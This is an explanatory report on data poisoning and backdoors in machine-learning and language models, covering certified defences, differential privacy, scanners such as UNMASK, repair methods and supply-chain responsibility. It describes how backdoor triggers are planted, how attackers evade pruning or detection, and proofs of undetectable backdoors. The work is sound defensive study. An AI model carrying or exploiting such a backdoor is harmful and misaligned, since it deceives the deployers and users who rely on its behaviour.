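Adversarial training examples are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger by chance. If the trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{15}$ possibilities, and ten million random guesses would have a one in 100 million chance of including the right one. A guided search does better if phrases close to the trigger also have some effect, because it can follow those effects to the trigger. But Souly and colleagues found that clean training can remove the reaction to similar phrases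 without removing the backdoor.

Adversarial training might narrow a backdoor's trigger without removing the backdoor. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted through adversarial training, and that the training sometimes made models better at recognising their triggers. A developer who then repeats the same tests would see fewer failures and might wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

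Kim and Lee's method of planting harmless triggers in the training data is closer to that of Geiping and colleagues, since both train the model on poison the developer made. Kim and Lee's method failed when they used six harmless triggers instead of four, which suggests that training on the wrong examples can backfire in language models too.

### Before or after the model learns the poison

Whether adversarial training can remove a backdoor from a finished model also depends on the size of the trigger. If the trigger is a faint pattern within the limit, adding it to a picture creates an adversarial example for that model. The search for damaging changes should tend to find that pattern or a similar one, and the developer can then train the model to answer correctly. OWASP's comparison is most convincing in this case, but an attacker can choose a trigger that exceeds the limit.

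Adversarial fine-tuning with a limit of 8/255 never produces a yellow square, so if that is the trigger, the training doesn't directly correct the model's response to it. The developer would have to add yellow squares to correctly labelled pictures, which requires a good guess at the trigger. The same applies when the trigger is a phrase.

Training a base model to resist poisoned data can protect whoever adapts it later. Geiping and colleagues trained a base model with their defence, then retrained its last layer on poisoned pictures without it. The attack succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 10% when they used the defence throughout and 100% when they never used it. A supplier could therefore pass on some resistance to a customer who lacks the skill and computing power to apply the defence. The test left the other layers unchanged, so a customer who fine-tunes the whole model would need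 to test the resistance again.

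## Training methods that limit the influence of any one sample

Filters, data distortion and adversarial training each depend on an assumption about the poison, for example that it stands out from clean data or stays within a size limit. A developer can avoid such assumptions by limiting how much any one sample can affect the result, whatever it contains. Two methods provably do this. Partition aggregation uses each sample to train only one of many models, which then vote. Differentially private training caps each sample's effect on the parameters and adds noise. Both guarantees weaken as the number of poisoned samples grows.

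### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a method for classifiers:

1. Choose a number of parts, $k$, and a fixed rule that assigns each sample to a part using only the sample's own content. For pictures, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides the sum by $k$ and takes the remainder.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Run all $k$ models on each new input and return the answer with the most votes.

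The rule that assigns a sample to a part must not depend on the other samples. If the developer assigned samples by their order in the dataset, one extra sample near the start could move all the later ones to different parts and change every model. Training also has to be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model. The developer therefore sorts the samples in each part and fixes the random numbers that training uses.

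Suppose that an attacker inserts one sample. It lands in one part, so the other $k-1$ models are exactly what they would have been without it. At worst, the affected model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up. If the leader would have had $n_1$ votes without the attack and the runner-up $n_2$, then after $r$ inserted samples the leader still wins as long as

$$n_1 - r > n_2 + r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r < \frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

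Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and the top answer gets 700 votes and the next gets 200. Then $r$ must be less than 250. An attacker who inserts 249 samples can narrow the vote to 451 against 449 but cannot change the result, while a 250th sample could produce a tie. Deleting a sample counts as one change, the same as inserting one. Altering a sample counts as two, because the new version may belong to a different part, so an attacker can alter up to 124 samples without changing the result.

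In practice, the developer sees only the votes of models that may already be poisoned, but the same argument applies to those votes. If the observed vote is 700 to 200, removing up to 249 planted samples would not have changed the answer. The answer may still be wrong for reasons other than those samples.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. If the trigger is a yellow square on a stop sign, for example, the developer counts the models' votes on the picture with the square. A few poisoned samples cannot change the result if models trained on clean data would recognise the sign by a wide enough margin of votes.

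### The loss of accuracy

Each model trains on only one part of the data, so it is less accurate than a model trained on all of it. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of inserted or deleted samples at which half of the test pictures are still correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
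|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 pictures) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Splitting the training data into more parts allows a larger margin, since even a unanimous vote of $k$ models withstands only about $k/2$ changes, but it also makes the individual models worse. The trade-off is worthwhile for digits, where splitting the data into 1,200 parts leaves each model about 50 pictures to train on, and each still gets 77% of digits right. A CIFAR-10 model trained on 50 pictures gets 23% right, and the vote is then wrong more often than not. The best CIFAR-10 result withstands nine changes,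 or 0.018% of the dataset, and its accuracy is more than 20 percentage points below that of ordinary training.

A second version protects only the labels. The models share features learned from all the unlabelled pictures, and the developer divides only the labels among the models. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the accuracy of the vote rose to 89.0%, and the vote on half of the test pictures withstood 392 falsified labels. This version would suit a company that takes its own photographs and pays a contractor to label them, but it gives no protection if an attacker can change the pictures.

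*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) assigns each sample to several models in a planned pattern, which improves the guarantee somewhat. Much larger improvements may not be possible. If a model needs $n$ samples to learn a task, a dataset of $N$ samples can be split into $N/n$ useful parts, and a nearly unanimous vote withstands about $N/(2n)$ changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit for any defence, and argues that partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of it when the models learn from as little data as possible. If the conjecture is right, stronger guarantees must come mainly from models that need fewer examples.

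### Model ensembles without a guarantee

OWASP's looser "model ensemble" control also splits the training set and trains a model on each part, but the developer ignores any model whose output deviates from the others instead of counting votes. OWASP warns that the control becomes less effective as the attacker poisons more of the data.

If an attacker plants 250 samples and the developer splits the data at random into ten parts, each part gets about 25 of them. If 25 are enough to poison a model, all ten models give the same wrong answer and none deviates. With 1,000 parts, the planted samples would reach about 221 models. That would not change the outcome of a vote with a wide margin, but the developer could no longer treat deviating models as rare exceptions.

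Unpoisoned models also give different predictions, especially when each was trained on little data. In the CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 parts, the typical model was wrong about three times out of four, so a deviation there would be no evidence of poisoning. Partition aggregation avoids this problem because nobody has to decide which models are poisoned. An ensemble of a few well-trained models is still useful for flagging possible poisoning, and it loses much less accuracy.

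In bagging, the developer draws each model's subset independently. One sample can therefore end up in several models, and the resulting guarantees are probabilistic.

### Differentially private training

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. It does this by making the training result almost the same with or without that record, which also limits the effect of any single poisoned sample.

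For neural networks, the usual method changes each training step as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient $g_i$ of each sample in the batch separately.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit $C$, shorten it to $C$. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to $C$, and divide by the batch size $B$.
4. Update the parameters with the result.

In one line, the update is

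$$\Theta \leftarrow \Theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. A poisoned sample whose gradient is 50 times the limit has no more effect on the step than one exactly at the limit. Clipping alone would still let small pushes in one direction add up over many steps, and the noise makes such pushes hard to distinguish from chance. (This noise goes into the gradients, unlike the noise that a developer adds to the data itself to distort it.)

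To state the guarantee, let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one sample, and let $S$ be any set of possible models, such as all those with a working backdoor. A training method $\mathcal{M}$ is differentially private if

$$P(\mathcal{M}(D') \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{M}(D) \in S) + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stricter limit, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance. If $\delta$ is zero, changing one sample can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$. An attacker who changes $m$ samples can apply this limit $m$ times in a row, so the factor grows to $e^{m\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

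| Poisoned samples | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 22,000 |
| 250 | $7 \times 10^{10}$ |

Suppose that training on clean data has a one in a million chance of producing a model that does what the attacker wants. With ten poisoned samples, the chance is at most 2.7 in a million. With 139 or more, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees no protection. The guarantee from partition aggregation weakens much more slowly, because each poisoned sample can change only one vote instead of multiplying the limit on the attacker's chances.

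Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used differential privacy as a defence against poisoning and then attacked it. They proved that at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, an attacker has to change at least seven samples to halve their expected distance from their goal. When $\delta$ is above zero, as in the clipping method, the protection is weaker, and enough poisoned samples might let the attacker reach the goal.

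Ma and colleagues tested simple regression models, adding the noise to the loss function or to the finished parameters. On an artificial dataset of 317 points at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing ten points had little effect, but the attacks grew steadily stronger as the number rose from 20 to 100. On a dataset of 1,598 wines, with a looser $\varepsilon$ of 1, changing 100 entries raised the predicted quality of a bad wine. The attacks always achieved less than the proof allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because the proof does not account for how a particular model learns, and because their attacks may not have been the best possible. The real protection could therefore be better than the guarantee, but a developer cannot rely on that.

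### VaultGemma and private language models

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, entirely with differential privacy. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest open model trained this way at release. Its privacy guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and applies to each individual sequence of 1,024 tokens.

At $\varepsilon = 2$, the factor is 7.4 for one sequence, about 500 million for ten, and about $10^{217}$ for 250. An attacker could affect 250 sequences with fewer than 250 documents, because training can split a long document into several sequences and the data mixture can include a document up to seven times. Each copy counts separately under the guarantee. VaultGemma's formal guarantee therefore provides no meaningful protection against an attack like the one by Souly and colleagues.

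The model may still be harder to poison than an ordinary one. When given the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, while every other Gemma model reproduced some. But this tested memorisation of individual passages. A backdoor is a pattern that repeats across hundreds of documents, and private training is meant to preserve patterns that many samples share.

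Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that a model trained with differential privacy learns a fact only after it appears several times in the training data. A planted association would presumably also need more repetition, though their experiments do not show how much more. The model also fails to learn rare true facts and tends to state false ones instead.

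Private training made VaultGemma much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On two standard tests, its scores were closer to those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

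Training also took a lot of computing power. Google Research's post announcing the model, *VaultGemma*, explains that the noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches. Each of VaultGemma's 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences, for roughly 53 trillion tokens in total. That is about nine times as many tokens as Olmo 3's pretraining used, and equivalent to four passes through a 13-trillion-token dataset.

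Private fine-tuning takes less computation, but it can cancel the benefit of fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles on AI topics new to it. The source articles supported 37.7% of the model's claims when it was fine-tuned without privacy, but only 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$, no better than the 32.9% before fine-tuning. Even that setting allows one sample to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 3,000.

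Work since VaultGemma has mostly focused on fine-tuning. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the method to a code-completion model. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies that fine-tune on their own data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained model, which suggests no larger one has replaced it.

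The VaultGemma team warns that private fine-tuning does not erase what a base model has already memorised. Private fine-tuning also gives no guarantee against a backdoor in the base model, because it limits only the influence of samples in the fine-tuning data.

### Federated learning and robust aggregation

In federated learning, several organisations or devices train one model without pooling their data. A central server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on its own data and returns the changed parameters, and the server combines them. Hospitals might do this to avoid sharing patient records.

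Federated learning gives an attacker more ways to tamper with the model. OWASP notes that some participants may be malicious. The server can't filter their training data because it never sees it. A malicious participant can also send back any parameters, without needing poisoned data. It can ignore an instruction to clip its gradients, so the server has to limit the size of each participant's whole update.

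If the server averages the updates, one participant can dominate the result. For example, if nine honest participants each submit an increase of about 0.1 to a parameter and a tenth submits an increase of 100, the average is about 10.1. Robust aggregation uses a calculation that a few extreme values cannot distort. Two examples are the median, which is about 0.1 here, and the trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values before averaging.

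As long as fewer than half of the participants are malicious, the median of the submitted values stays within the range of the honest ones. An attacker can respond by submitting values within that range that push in the same direction every round, or by registering enough fake participants to form a majority. Robust aggregation can also discard honest contributions, such as an unusual update from a hospital that treats a rare disease.

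These methods may not help if the server that combines participants' updates is the attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes such an attack on language models that answer questions. As a defence, participants added light noise to their updates, both with and without secure aggregation, a technique that hides individual updates from the server. The attack still worked, and the noise made the model clearly less useful. The noise was too light to count as practical differential privacy, so the result does not show what stronger noise would do.

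### Voting at the scale of a language model

Partition aggregation could in principle give a language model a guarantee against 250 planted documents, but it would take at least 501 models, even if their vote were unanimous. If a developer split Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens among them, each would get about 12 billion, roughly the number Souly and colleagues used to train their smallest model, which had 600 million parameters. The developer would have to run all 501 small models to produce each word.

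The models would also have to vote on each token, because hundreds of models would rarely generate the same sentence. A backdoor that changes one token can change every later token, so the guarantee for a whole answer would be only as strong as its closest vote. Even without an attack, models of this size would probably often predict different next tokens.

A smaller ensemble might still force an attacker to plant several times as many documents. With the training data split into ten parts, 250 planted documents come to about 25 per model, well below the 100 that were too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. This is an unproven extrapolation from one type of backdoor, and an attacker who knows the rule for assigning documents could target a bare majority of the parts.

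The guarantee is more practical for a narrow task with few possible answers. For example, a company could fine-tune a pretrained language model to sort customer emails into categories. If it splits 10,000 labelled emails into 50 parts and trains a copy of the model on each, every copy gets about 200 emails, which may be enough because the model already learned the language in pretraining. If all 50 copies then vote for the same category, 24 planted emails could not change the result. However, all the copies start from the same base model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

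## What a buyer can check or repair in a finished model

An organisation that downloads a finished model cannot filter or distort the maker's training data, but it can check the model and try to repair it. Because it has the parameters, it can verify the files, examine the model's internal calculations, remove parts of the network and retrain the rest. A customer of a hosted service can only send inputs and look at the outputs, unless the provider also offers fine-tuning.

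### Signatures and checksums

A model's maker signs it by using a secret key to produce a signature from the files' checksum. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those files. This protects a buyer if someone swaps the model on a download site. An unsigned checksum would not, because the attacker could swap that too.

A valid signature or matching checksum doesn't show that a model's training was clean. Both checks still pass if poisoned documents got into the pretraining data or if the maker deliberately planted a backdoor.

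OWASP points out that a model usually comes as several files, including settings, a vocabulary and the code that runs it. Changing any of them can change the model's behaviour, so the signature has to cover them all. A group at the Open Source Security Foundation has been working on a common specification for such signatures. A deployer that fine-tunes the model changes its parameters, so the maker's signature no longer matches and the deployer has to sign the new version.

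For models from less trusted sources, OWASP also suggests scanning the files for hidden commands, listing the model's layers before loading it, and running it in isolation while watching for unexpected network traffic. These checks can find malicious software packaged with a model, but they will probably miss a learned backdoor because it consists of ordinary numbers in the model's normal layers.

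A customer of a hosted model has no model file to check, and the provider may replace the model without notice. Rerunning a fixed set of prompts can reveal that something has changed, but identical answers don't prove that the model is the same.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest repair is to continue training the model on clean data, but results have varied widely. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, training on 100,000 clean samples almost eliminated a backdoor in a Llama model. Most of the backdoors in Kim and Lee's Llama 2 model still worked after training on 128 clean samples.

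How the attacker planted the backdoor also matters. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a newer kind of language model. Most language models write one token after another, but a masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills in several at a time. It learns to do this by restoring tokens that the training software has hidden. The attack changes how the software hides tokens in the poisoned examples. This requires control of the training process as well as some of the data, so a dishonest model maker could do it but someone who only plants documents on the web could not.

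On a small model trained on Wikipedia text, with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, this backdoor attack succeeded 78.9% of the time with one trigger and 98.8% with another. Ordinary data poisoning at the same rate succeeded 0% and 9.4% of the time with the same triggers.

Cao and colleagues tested the repair on a model trained with 2.5% poisoned data. They continued training it on clean text for up to 75,000 steps, as many as the original training took, and concluded that the backdoor was more persistent than one planted by ordinary poisoning. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that clean fine-tuning left intact both this backdoor and one from a second attack on such models. A buyer who trains for 75,000 steps uses about as much computing power as training a clean model from scratch.

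The test used a model with only 139 million parameters, and the attack does not work directly on models that generate text one token at a time. The result is therefore a warning about dishonest makers, but buyers cannot use it to predict how well clean fine-tuning would repair an ordinary chatbot.

### Pruning and fine-pruning

Pruning removes neurons that clean inputs hardly use. A backdoor may depend on those neurons, so removing them could disable it without much loss of accuracy. In fine-pruning, the buyer then fine-tunes the pruned model on clean data, which can restore lost accuracy and may also overwrite what remains of the backdoor. An attacker who expects pruning can try to place the backdoor in neurons that the model needs.

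Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested six versions of the idea. Despite the title, the model was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they used to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They removed attention heads, the components that determine how strongly the words in a sentence influence each other. Their gradient-based method works as follows:

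1. Fine-tune the suspect model on clean reviews and calculate how sensitive the loss is to each head's parameters.
2. Remove the least important heads, a few at a time, until accuracy on held-out reviews falls below 85%. Then restore the most important heads from the last group.
3. Return to the model as downloaded, remove the same heads, and fine-tune what is left on the clean reviews.

One backdoor used a rare sentence structure as its trigger, and the other used a writing style such as the Bible's. The table shows how often each repaired model classified negative reviews as positive, for three of the six pruning methods and four older repairs.

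| Repair | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Maximum-entropy fine-tuning | 49.2% | 29.8% |
| PURE, an earlier pruning method | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Pruning guided by reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Bayesian pruning | 37.4% | 29.5% |

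The best pruning method lowered the rate by about ten percentage points for the first trigger and seven for the second, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But raising the learning rate without pruning worked almost as well. Its results differed from those of the best pruning method by 1.6 and 0.1 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Chapagain and colleagues give no rate for a model without a backdoor, so some of the remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes on oddly written sentences.

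A buyer would also struggle to choose between these repairs. Without knowing the trigger, they can measure only accuracy on clean reviews, which was between 91.3% and 92.8% for every method in the table. Maximum-entropy fine-tuning made the first backdoor more effective than ordinary fine-tuning did, but its clean accuracy of 91.4% would not have revealed this. The best method also differed between the two triggers.

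### Selective Amnesia

Ordinary fine-tuning may barely affect a backdoor, since clean samples produce only small gradients. Selective Amnesia gets around this by first making the model wrong. As OWASP describes it, the buyer fine-tunes the model in two steps:

1. Train it on clean inputs with random labels, so that it forgets both its real task and the backdoor.
2. Train it on a small set of clean inputs with correct labels, so that it relearns the real task only.

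The random labels make the loss high, so the first step changes the parameters a lot even though none of the inputs contains the trigger. The buyer doesn't need to know what the trigger is. According to OWASP, the method was about 30 times faster than training from scratch on handwritten digits, and it can work with clean data amounting to only 0.1% of the original training set. That is 60 pictures for a standard set of 60,000 digits.

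OWASP gives no results for language models. The method should be easy to try on a language model that sorts emails into a few categories, because the buyer can assign the categories at random. A general chatbot has no short list of labels to shuffle, and the buyer would have to restore everything the chatbot knew. For a model trained on as much text as Olmo 3, 0.1% of the training text would be about 5.9 billion tokens. That is half of what Souly and colleagues used to train a 600-million-parameter model from scratch, so a much larger model might not recover fully.

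### Scanning for backdoors

After any of these repairs, the buyer still doesn't know whether the model originally had a backdoor. Scanners are meant to detect backdoors, and each relies on an assumption about the trigger or the planted output.

Chapagain and colleagues cite several older scanners that try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for inputs that set off the hidden behaviour. This is most practical when the trigger is a short string of tokens. They note that ONION, which did badly against Kim and Lee's grammatical trigger, also struggles with triggers based on writing style.

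*BAIT* (2025) takes the opposite approach and tries to reconstruct the attacker's planted output. Cao and colleagues describe it as a black-box method, which queries the model without seeing its parameters. It could therefore, in principle, suit a customer of a hosted service. It assumes there is a specific output to find, such as a command or sentence, so it seems less suited to a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests in many different ways.

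For masked diffusion models, Wang and colleagues developed UNMASK, which checks each prompt before the model answers it. In one of their test models, adding the word "Please" to a prompt could produce a command that deletes a folder of sensitive data. UNMASK assumes that a trigger strongly affects the answer and fits poorly with the words around it. It blanks out each token of the prompt in turn and calculates

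$$\text{suspicion} = \text{influence} \times \frac{m}{m+c}$$

Influence measures how much the predicted answer changes when a token is missing from the prompt. The model assigns that token probability $c$ given the rest of the prompt and $m$ when the whole prompt is blank. Suppose $m$ is 0.001 for two tokens. If the surrounding words raise the first token's probability to 0.1, the fraction $m/(c+m)$ is about 0.01 and the token looks harmless, however much it influences the answer. If they lower the second token's probability to 0.0001, the fraction is about 0.91, and the token looks suspicious if its influence is also strong.

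UNMASK flags a prompt if its most suspicious token scores above a threshold, which the deployer sets using clean prompts. Across 40 combinations of attack, model and other settings, it caught 99.3% of prompts with a trigger while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. The best of seven adapted older methods caught 54.8%. UNMASK's false-alarm rate is still high for a busy product, since it would hold back 500 of every 10,000 ordinary prompts.

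Once UNMASK has found a trigger, the deployer can use it to guide the model's repair. The deployer trains one copy of the model to match a frozen copy's predictions on 512 clean prompts. This lowered the average attack success rate from 95% to 1% and largely preserved the model's ordinary performance.

These are the best repair results among the recent tests on language models, but they depend on seeing the trigger first. A buyer who runs UNMASK on a thousand clean prompts before deployment will learn nothing about a trigger that isn't in any of them. UNMASK is a runtime control that can lead to a repair after somebody has tried the attack. It also requires access to the model's parameters and a model that can fill in a blank anywhere in a prompt, which models that write one token after another can't do directly.

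The tests included triggers of several tokens and ordinary words. In one configuration, the team also simulated an attacker who trained the backdoor to have less influence on the first prediction, which made the attack much less successful. A trigger based on meaning, such as any question about Ronald Reagan, would violate the second assumption, because the name fits the question.

| Method | What it looks for | What it assumes |
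|---|---|---|
| ONION | Words that make a prompt less predictable | The trigger is out of place |
| Trigger reconstruction | An input that sets off the hidden behaviour | The search can reach the trigger |
| BAIT | The attacker's planted output | The backdoor has a specific output |
| UNMASK | Tokens that control the answer but don't fit the prompt | The trigger is influential and out of context |

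### Altering prompts to a hosted model

Customers of a hosted model cannot prune it, but they can alter their own prompts to try to damage a backdoor's trigger. Cao and colleagues tested this by planting a backdoor triggered by an emoji in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and having another model paraphrase each prompt. The attack success rate fell only from 100% to 94.9%, because the emoji often survived. The share of ordinary questions that the model answered acceptably also fell, from 82.8% to 66.4%.

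Deleting random tokens from the prompt worked no better. When the researchers deleted fewer than 10%, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in most cases. When they deleted 10% or more, even a model without a backdoor gave acceptable answers to fewer than 70% of questions. A customer could delete every emoji, but would first have to guess that the trigger was an emoji.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

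Suppose a bank pays another company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest supplier who keeps a secret key to the model. With the key, the supplier can get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, and could sell this service to applicants. The paper proves two results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

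The first covers any classifier that the bank can only query. If secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security assumes, a supplier can add a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) The bank could test the model on millions of applications without detecting the backdoor.

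The second result applies even if the bank has all the parameters and the training data. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model, $\tilde h$ one with a backdoor, and $A$ any efficient test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Then

$$\left|\,P(A(\tilde h)=1) - P(A(h)=1)\,\right| \leq \text{negligible}$$

so the test raises the alarm almost equally often for both. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The proofs assume that certain problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. For the first kind these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and for the second they concern finding a hidden pattern in random data. The supplier runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses, so checking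 the data would not reveal the backdoor either.

The second result leaves open whether someone could hide a backdoor equally well in a large network trained in the usual way, so it does not support the paper's broader conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first result is enough to show that customers of a hosted classifier cannot be certain from testing that it has no backdoor. A buyer who has the parameters of a large language model may still find some backdoors, but a clean scan cannot prove that there are none.

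Both results concern a dishonest maker, and scanners may do better when the maker is honest but someone else poisoned the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning probably cannot produce an undetectable backdoor, because spectral signatures tend to expose it. A buyer therefore needs evidence about the maker as well as the model.

Repairing the model without first finding the backdoor can fail too. The backdoors in the first result can survive further training by gradient descent, and whether those in the second can is an open question. The paper also analyses adding random noise to each input, which a customer using a hosted model could do. The noise neutralises the backdoor if the buyer knows how large the supplier's changes to an input can be. But a supplier who knows how much noise the buyer will add can prepare larger changes, and enough noise to neutralise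 those may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a buyer can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose that a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and calculates

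$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

The random number cancels because $(x+u)+(y-u)=x+y$. All three uses of the program are correct about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). If the user repeats this with many different values of $u$, the most common answer is almost certainly right, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

A buyer can similarly correct a suspect model's answer to one input by using its answers to others. Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the input, as when a price rises by a fixed amount for every extra kilometre. The correct price for an input is then the average of the correct prices for two inputs equally far on either side of it. If the buyer queries the model on many random pairs of this kind and combines the answers, a backdoor that affects only the attacker's chosen input has little influence on the result. The queries have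 to look like ordinary inputs, because the model is usually accurate on those. Adding a little noise to the suspicious input is not enough, because a dishonest maker can also corrupt the answers for everything close to it.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that versions of this approach work if the correct outputs are close to a linear or polynomial function. For yes-or-no answers, one of their methods produces a whole clean model if the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. They guarantee that the new model will be accurate and essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. All of their methods need only queries, so in principle the customer of a hosted model could use them without the provider's help.

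The conditions apply to the real relationship between inputs and correct outputs, which the supplier cannot tamper with, but the buyer has to know enough about that relationship to trust that the conditions hold. The paper shows that no such method can work for every kind of data, and it calls its evidence for practical use preliminary. An insurer whose prices nearly follow a simple formula might be able to use the technique. The proofs give no guarantee for a chatbot, because there is no reason to think the right answers to people's questions follow a linear formula or a shallow decision tree.

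## Who applies the controls when a supplier trains the model

A buyer can test a finished model and sometimes repair it, but only an organisation that trains a model can filter or distort the training data. People often ask who is "responsible" for such a control, and the word can mean any of three things:

- who is able to apply the control, because they have the data, the parameters and the means to train
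- who has agreed to apply it, in a contract or some other commitment
- who answers for the harm if the control fails or nobody applies it

The work of training a model can be split between several organisations. Suppose a hospital buys a triage assistant, which reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and suggests how urgently each patient needs to be seen. The vendor built it by fine-tuning a research laboratory's open-weight language model (one whose parameters anybody can download) on 20,000 past cases, which a contractor had labelled by urgency. The vendor runs the finished model on its own servers.

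Suppose somebody planted a few hundred documents in the laboratory's pretraining data that make the assistant rate an emergency as minor when it reads a certain phrase. Only the laboratory could have filtered out those documents, but it never agreed to do so and released the model without a warranty. The vendor promised the hospital a model free of malicious training data, although it had never seen the pretraining data. A patient who is harmed will probably blame the hospital, which could not have filtered the data and had not promised to.

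Deployers sometimes have to pay for what their systems do, regardless of how the law treats their suppliers. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), cites a Canadian ruling that made an airline pay a customer $812.02 because the airline's chatbot had contradicted its bereavement policy. The case did not involve poisoned data, but the hospital could likewise have to pay for what its system does.

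### OWASP's position

According to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a supplier that trains a model is "responsible, but not accountable per se" for unwanted content in the training data, including poisoned samples. For organisations that use outside models, the overview adds that "supplier boundaries do not remove accountability".

The two statements are compatible if "responsible" means having to do the work and "accountable" means answering for the result. The supplier has to keep poisoned data out of the training set because nobody else can, and the deployer still answers for what its product does. "Per se" then means the supplier does not automatically answer for a failure but may have agreed to do so. The Exchange advises buyers to check licences, warranties and contracts for such an agreement, or accept the risk.

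However, the same page defines accountability as being able to demonstrate the measures taken and the processes that led to them. By that definition, the laboratory is best placed to be accountable for filtering the pretraining data, because it knows what it removed. The hospital could be accountable only for its own decisions, such as what evidence it asked for and why it went ahead.

The Exchange's advice fits this narrower duty. If an organisation cannot apply a control itself, it should require the supplier to apply it and verify the evidence. This is reasonable to ask of a hospital as long as the supplier provides evidence. If the supplier refuses, the hospital is accountable for a control it could neither apply nor check.

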